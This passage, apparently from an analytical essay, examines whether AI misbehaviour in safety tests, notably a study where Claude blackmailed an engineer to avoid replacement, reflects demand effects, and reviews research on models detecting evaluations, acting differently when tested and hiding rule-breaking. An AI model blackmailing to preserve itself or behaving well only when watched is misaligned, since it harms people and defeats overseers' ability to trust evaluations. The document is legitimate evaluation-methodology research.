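2. The model infers from these cues what the test is meant to show.
3. It misbehaves because of that inference.
4. The misbehaviour therefore says little about what the model is disposed to do elsewhere.

Summerfield and his colleagues do not go as far as this conclusion. They think current methods are too weak to support strong claims that AI systems do or don't scheme.

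The human evidence bears mainly on whether a model misbehaves because it has guessed what an experiment is testing. People who know a hypothesis often behave much like people who don't, and telling them the hypothesis shifts their responses by only about 0.2 SD on average. So if a model writes that it is probably in a test of blackmail, a critic has evidence that it guessed the test's purpose but still has to show that the guess caused the misbehaviour.

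The comparison with animals also suggests a simpler objection, that a language model could respond to a cue without inferring the purpose of the test. *Lessons from a Chimp* likens Nim to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping its hoof but was responding to its trainer's breathing, without knowing what was being tested. Willison's blog post about the blackmail study, *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's concession that the scenario may have had a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses a detail such as the affair simply because the prompt mentions it. If that is what happened, the critics are right to distrust the test, even if the model did not guess its purpose.

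### What researchers expect and what they want

In most psychology experiments, a participant who has guessed the hypothesis also knows how to please the researcher. In a safety test, it is less clear what would please the researcher, who can predict blackmail without wanting it. Developers usually want their models to behave well, and they train them to refuse to do harm. A model that correctly infers that a test is about blackmail might therefore behave better. People in Sigall's experiment faced a similar conflict, and they chose to look good rather than do what the experimenter expected.

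Researchers make two opposite complaints about tests that models recognise. Some suspect that the models misbehave because the scenario calls for it, so the tests exaggerate the problem. Others suspect that the models behave better than they otherwise would, so the tests understate it. Both could be right about different tests, but showing that a model recognised a test does not show whether this made it behave better or worse.

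The blackmail study provides some evidence about the direction of any demand effect. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to assess, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Claude blackmailed more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested. We would expect the reverse if Claude blackmailed because it thought researchers wanted it to.

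This result comes from comparing runs (separate attempts by the same model) in which Claude said different things, so it resembles a comparison of guessers with non-guessers. Its advantage is that the runs share the same model and prompt and differ only because the model's word choice is partly random, whereas human guessers may be more attentive or experienced than non-guessers. Even so, something earlier in the reasoning may have led to both the remark and the decision. For example, a run that begins by treating replacement as an emergency may be more likely both to call the situation real and to end in blackmail.

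### Models that say they are in a test

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and sometimes they write that they may be in a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often.

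Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested whether models answer differently when they remark on being tested. They used eight open-weight models and four sets of 500 items: harmful requests, scenarios in which misbehaviour would be useful to the model, moral dilemmas and political statements. They ran each model ten times on every item and compared the runs that contained such a remark with those that didn't. The answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points, mainly on the harmful requests.

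They also added remarks to reasoning that had none and removed them from reasoning that had some. They measured the effects with Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Adding a remark roughly a third of the way through the reasoning had an effect of at most 0.06, and removing remarks had an effect of at most 0.12.

The models already behaved well on most of the items, so recognising a test could have made their behaviour much worse but only slightly better. In the scenarios where misbehaviour would be useful, the results showed little or no difference for any model in any comparison. This is fairly good evidence that writing that they may be in a test does not lead these models to misbehave.

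On the political statements, a remark at the start of the reasoning made noncommittal answers 11.3 points more common (ω = 0.27), but a remark a third of the way through had almost no effect (ω = 0.01). Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. If so, many spontaneous remarks are like a hypothesis that a participant thinks of only during the debriefing. The results for removing remarks are harder to interpret, because the models often wrote a new remark after the researchers cut the old one, and may still have treated the situation as a test even when no remark remained.

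Two other teams did find causal effects. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied covert misbehaviour, such as breaking a rule and hiding it. Hobbhahn's *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) reports that this misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed the model's awareness of the test and less common when they added it. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) found, in Bharadwaj's summary, that newer open-weight models more often remark that they are being tested, and that this makes them look safer than they are.

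The effect may be real in a few models and close to zero in most, which would reconcile these results. According to Knecht and colleagues, the causal evidence for the opposing view came from one model on one benchmark. Their own averages cover eight models, and one of these, Qwen3-32B, accounted for most of the change on harmful requests. Where Schoen's and Aranguri's teams found an effect, recognising the test made models behave better, so those findings don't support dismissing misbehaviour as a demand effect.

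All three studies measured whether a model recognises a test, which is very different from knowing the hypothesis. It is closer to what Silverman's students knew when they learned that they were "subjects in an experiment". Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, examined the same kind of knowledge by stating it in the prompt. They gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when told that the situation was real.

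Telling models that the situation was real also lowered compliance, which we would not expect if believing in a test were the cause. Perhaps a request seems more serious when a model is told either that it is being tested or that the situation is real. The result also depends on the scoring method, because these figures come from a language model judging the responses, and the difference almost disappeared when Nayan and colleagues counted keywords instead.

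Describing the situation as hypothetical made a few models comply much more often, by 30 points in one case. Similarly, people picked up Orne's snake because they had concluded that the experimenter wouldn't let it bite them. A model could likewise blackmail a fictional engineer because it has inferred that nobody will get hurt. That would be an effect of recognising the test, but it wouldn't require any belief about what the researchers predict.

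### Models that know what a test is for

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* addresses more directly whether a model acts on a hypothesis. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B requests from FORTRESS, a benchmark designed to test safeguards, and sorted its remarks by what it thought the test was about. In some runs, it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and in others that the user was testing its boundaries. Its compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher in the runs that mentioned its ability, depending on the condition.

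The researchers then added remarks of both kinds to reasoning that had none, and 10 of the 11 remarks changed compliance in the predicted direction. That would happen by chance only about 0.6% of the time if the remarks were independent, but they probably weren't, since remarks about the same idea should have similar effects. The count also doesn't measure how large the changes were. Qwen3-32B reacted most to harmful requests of the models in Knecht's study, so other models may show a much smaller gap.

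FORTRESS is a safety benchmark, and a model misbehaves more on it when it wrongly thinks the test is of its ability, and less when it thinks, roughly correctly, that the test is about its boundaries. In both cases, it gives the response that would pass the test it thinks it is taking, much like Page's students who treated the rating scales as a quiz. If other models do the same, critics may be right that a model's beliefs about the test cause some misbehaviour, but wrong about which beliefs.

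In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), independent researcher Joy Bose adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiment for AI models. In Asch's experiment, people judge the length of lines after several confederates have all given the same wrong answer, and about a third of participants go along with the group. Bose's models read wrong answers from five scripted agents before giving their own. Bose told the models in some runs that this was a replication of Asch's experiment, and in others described it as a routine group task. Bose also wrote a version that replaced the lines with invented strings of symbols, which the models were less likely to have seen in their training data.

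| Model | Task | Conformed when the experiment was unnamed | Conformed when it was named |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | Lines | 0% | 83.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | Symbols | 0% | 39.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Lines | 0% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Symbols | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lines | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% |

With 120 runs in each cell, the effect on gpt-oss-120B is far too large to be chance. When the model conformed, it stated the correct answer and then overrode it to agree with the group. None of the experiments in which people were told the hypothesis produced anything like this. It is the best evidence so far that naming a hypothesis in a prompt can make a model behave as the hypothesis predicts.

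However, Bose supplied the experiment's name, so his test measured how models react to a cue, not to their own guess. As he points out, the name may also have worked as an instruction, since "conformity" roughly describes the expected response. None of the models conformed in the runs without the name, though they might well have recognised Asch's famous lines without help. Either they failed to recognise the experiment or they recognised it and answered correctly anyway. Asking them in separate runs whether they recognised it would have shown which.

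Llama 3.3 70B may have learned how people behave in an experiment without acting on it. When Bose named the experiment and described the model as cooperative and fond of harmony, the model conformed in 46.2% of runs with lines, which Asch used, but only 3.8% with symbols. A general tendency to agree should have affected both tasks, so the model had probably learned how people behave in Asch's original experiment. Yet when Bose named the experiment without the personality description, the model hardly ever conformed.

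Even with gpt-oss-120B, naming an effect in the prompt didn't always produce it. Bose also tested the model for the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The effect never appeared, whether or not the prompt named it. Naming anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences an estimate, made no difference either. A critic who cites the Asch result to explain away some other behaviour therefore needs evidence about that behaviour.

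### Reactions that leave no trace in the reasoning

Most of this evidence relies on what models write, and a model may react to a test without mentioning it. Heidari and colleagues looked for signs of this inside six open-weight models, using a probe, a simple statistical measure of a model's internal activity, to separate test prompts from ordinary conversations. The probe's best score was above 0.7 in every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses showed no sign of noticing a test, and the correlation between the probe's score and what the model wrote was never stronger than 0.19.

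This could mean that models detect tests without saying so, or that the probe measures something else, such as the format of the prompt. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no better than that from a random measure of internal activity. Nayan and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models directly whether a prompt came from a test. Several models that had done well fell to chance or below once the researchers separated a prompt's purpose from its format.

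Clearer evidence comes from models that researchers trained to behave differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add a certain kind of label to code more often in test-like settings. When the researchers suppressed every remark about testing that they could detect, a gap of 7.0% between test-like and ordinary settings remained in one model, and 65.3% in a smaller one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also reports test-like behaviour increasing without a proportional increase in remarks about testing. These experiments show that models can react to tests without mentioning them, but not how common this is in models that weren't trained to do it.

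*Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports that, in ordinary models, prompt wording predicted refusals more reliably than the test awareness models expressed in their reasoning. The analysis covers about 32,000 runs from six models. This finding fits the human evidence that cues can change responses even when participants don't guess the hypothesis correctly. It also explains why Anthropic researchers warn that choosing transcripts with no remarks about testing is far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness. They chose their main case studies this way in a later set of audits.

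### Why hiding the purpose may not help

Psychologists usually try to prevent demand effects by hiding an experiment's design, but with language models this can cause a different problem. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) used an OpenAI model to simulate shoppers deciding whether to buy 40 grocery products. They varied each product's price from zero to twice the usual amount and told the model only the current price, as researchers would with people.

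The model filled in details that Gui and Toubia had left out, and those details changed with the price. When the current price was higher, the model also supplied a higher price for the shopper's last purchase and for a competing product, so the simulated experiment varied several things at once. A real shopper's last purchase doesn't change when a researcher changes today's price. In the simulation, purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas in a survey of 991 people, fewer said they would buy a product as its price rose. Every model that Gui and Toubia tested gave better results when it was told about the experiment's design.

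The same thing could happen in a safety test that never mentions testing. Suppose researchers compare two scenarios, and a firm plans to replace a model in only one of them. The model may infer that a firm that replaces its systems abruptly is badly run, and respond to the bad management. The difference in its behavior between the scenarios would be misleading, but it wouldn't be a demand effect.

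Revealing the design is a poor remedy in safety research, where the aim is to learn what the model itself would do, because telling it about the experiment could change its behavior. Gui and Toubia want a model to predict what people would do, and it can know about the experiment without that distorting its prediction. Safety researchers would do better to specify the details that matter, such as why the firm is replacing the model, and keep them the same in both versions. However, Gui and Toubia warn that a model may give too much weight to details stated in the prompt.

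### How models differ from human participants

The human findings show that a correct guess about the hypothesis is not enough to establish a demand effect. They don't show that models resist demand, and there are several reasons to think models might be more susceptible than people.

Developers train models to work out what users want and to provide it. In the economists' model, φ is the strength of a participant's wish to please the researcher, and this training could give a language model a much higher φ than an MTurk participant has. Even a vague idea of what the researcher wanted might then change the model's behaviour a good deal. But developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, even when the user seems to want them carried out very much. In a test of blackmail, this second kind of training works against a demand effect. It is hard to predict which tendency will be stronger,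 and the results for Qwen3-32B suggest that it depends on what the model takes the test to be about.

A model also has no money at stake, whereas a person who gives more in the dictator game to please the researcher keeps less for herself. This is a good reason not to apply the dictator game's results directly to models. However, Mummolo and Peterson's respondents could have confirmed the hypothesis without losing money, and there was no reliable sign that they did so. An action's value to a participant needn't depend on money either. In the economists' model, a strong trained tendency to refuse blackmail could play the same role as a person's reluctance to give up money.

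If a model can respond to a cue without stating a guess, a transcript that never mentions the test is little reassurance that the cue had no effect. Nichols and Maner found that the same is true of people. This makes self-reports less useful for both, but it doesn't suggest that models are more compliant than people. Experiments that assign cues at random avoid the problem because they compare models' behavior across conditions and don't rely on self-reports.

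Probably the most important difference is that a thousand runs of one model are more like one person taking part a thousand times, with no memory of the earlier sessions, than like a thousand people. In a human sample, the effects of people who help the researcher and people who rebel can partly cancel out. If a model reliably reacts in one way, this doesn't happen, and the effect could be much larger than the human average. Asking the model to play many different people may not fix this. Hazra, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS*, note that simulated people can turn into caricatures of their groups, and that the spread of their opinions can be wrong even when the average looks plausible.

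A model that reliably ignores what researchers expect would show no demand effect. Bose found one model that conformed in most runs and two that almost never did. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* reports that test awareness affects safety behaviour differently in different models. Averages across models can hide these differences, just as averages across people can. In Knecht's study, adding remarks about testing made one model's political answers 26.1 points more left-leaning, while the other models whose answers changed became more noncommittal. The human average and the average of eight models are therefore both poor guides to any particular model, so a critic needs evidence about the model whose behaviour she wants to explain.

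### A test for a particular case

That evidence is easier to get from a model than from people, because researchers can run the same model on the same prompt with and without a cue. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this approach to test explanations of a model's answers. The researchers sampled a model ten times with a cue to a particular answer and ten times without it. They counted the cue as having an effect if it made that answer at least 50 percentage points more common, and as having little or no effect if it changed the rate by at most 15 points. In every case they kept, the model's answer agreed with the cue, so only the runs without the cue could show whether it would have given that answer anyway.

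To test for a demand effect, researchers could run a scenario in three versions and compare how often the model misbehaves in each. In the first, they would tell the model that they expect models to misbehave (a positive cue). In the second, they would tell it that they expect models to behave well (a negative cue). The third would have no cue.

They would also need to know what the model infers. In separate runs, they could stop the model before it acts and ask what result the researchers expect. Unlike a person, a model without memory carries nothing over from one run to the next, so the questioning and the behaviour can't affect each other. As with Orne's pre-experimental inquiry, the answers would still show only what the model can infer when asked, which may be more than it infers while acting. Asking what result the researchers would prefer would also be useful, since a model may answer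 that question differently.

Here are two hypothetical cases with invented numbers. In both, the model misbehaves in 30% of runs without a cue.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses with no cue | 20% | 50% |
| Correct guesses with the positive cue | 80% | 90% |
| Misbehaviour with no cue | 30% | 30% |
| Misbehaviour with the positive cue | 34% | 54% |
| Effect per changed guess | 7 points | 60 points |
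| Misbehaviour due to guesses with no cue | About 1 point | 30 points |

In case A, the cue raises the rate of correct guesses by 60 points and the rate of misbehaviour by 4. If the cue affects misbehaviour only by changing guesses, the effect per changed guess is 4 / 0.60, or about 7 points. The model guesses correctly in 20% of runs without a cue, so guessing accounts for about 0.20 × 7, or 1.4 points, of the original 30. Even if it had guessed correctly in every run, guessing could account for only about 7 points. The critic would be wrong about this model, although the model can often identify the test's purpose.

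In case B, the effect is 24 / 0.40, or 60 points per changed guess. Without a cue, the model guesses correctly in half of the runs, which contributes 0.50 × 60, or 30 points. Guessing therefore accounts for all of the misbehaviour, and the critic would be right.

Researchers can use the negative cue to check this calculation. Suppose the cue reduces correct guesses in case B from 50% to 10%. If the explanation is right, misbehaviour should fall from 30% to about 6%. If misbehaviour stays near 30%, the positive cue probably worked in some other way. For example, the model may have taken it as permission to misbehave, much as the strong cue in the trust game worked as a request. Researchers could also add a sentence stating an irrelevant expectation, such as one about the length of the answer, because Nayan's results suggest that a model may react to almost any statement about its situation.

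Detecting small effects requires many runs. With 1,000 runs in each version, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point increase in case A is about 0 to 8 points, or 0 to 13 points per changed guess. With 10,000 runs, the interval per changed guess would be about 4.5 to 9 points, ignoring any error in measuring the guesses. *Would this change your answer?* used ten runs per version, which is enough to detect very large effects but far too few for an effect this small.

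More runs of the same scenario don't show whether the result holds in others, so researchers should vary the scenario too. Varying it also helps them find reactions that cancel out. With a yes-or-no outcome, they can't look for a wider spread of scores, because a misbehaviour rate of *p* always has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). If a cue raises misbehaviour by 20 points in half of the scenarios and lowers it by 20 in the other half, the average and the spread stay the same, so researchers would have to compare each scenario with and without the cue to see the change.

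### When demand does explain the misbehaviour

Even if demand explains all of a model's blackmail, as in case B, we can still learn a lot about the model's dispositions from the result. A disposition can depend on circumstances, and a model that blackmails people when it thinks somebody expects it to has a dangerous one. Users can give a model the same impression outside a test, deliberately or by accident.

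Anthropic's researchers defend the blackmail study partly on these grounds. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Aengus Lynch, who worked on the study, acknowledges that the scenario closes off alternatives until the harmful option looks best, but denies that this amounts to telling the model what to do, since the model can always accept being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger says the researchers made it very clear that the results came from stress-testing and not from normal use. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends artificial scenarios more generally.

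Whether this defence succeeds depends on what the researchers claim. If they claim only that a model can be led to blackmail somebody, a demand effect is no objection, because a model that responds to the experiment's cues has still been led to do it. If they claim that it would blackmail people in ordinary use, the objection is serious unless ordinary use contains similar cues. Orne's snake experiment was likewise good evidence of what people will do when they trust an experimenter to keep them safe, even though it was poor evidence about hypnosis.

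The reason for the misbehaviour also matters. Orne's participants were right that the experimenter would protect them. A model that blackmails an engineer on the assumption that he is fictional may also be right in the test, but the same assumption would lead it to do harm if the engineer were real.
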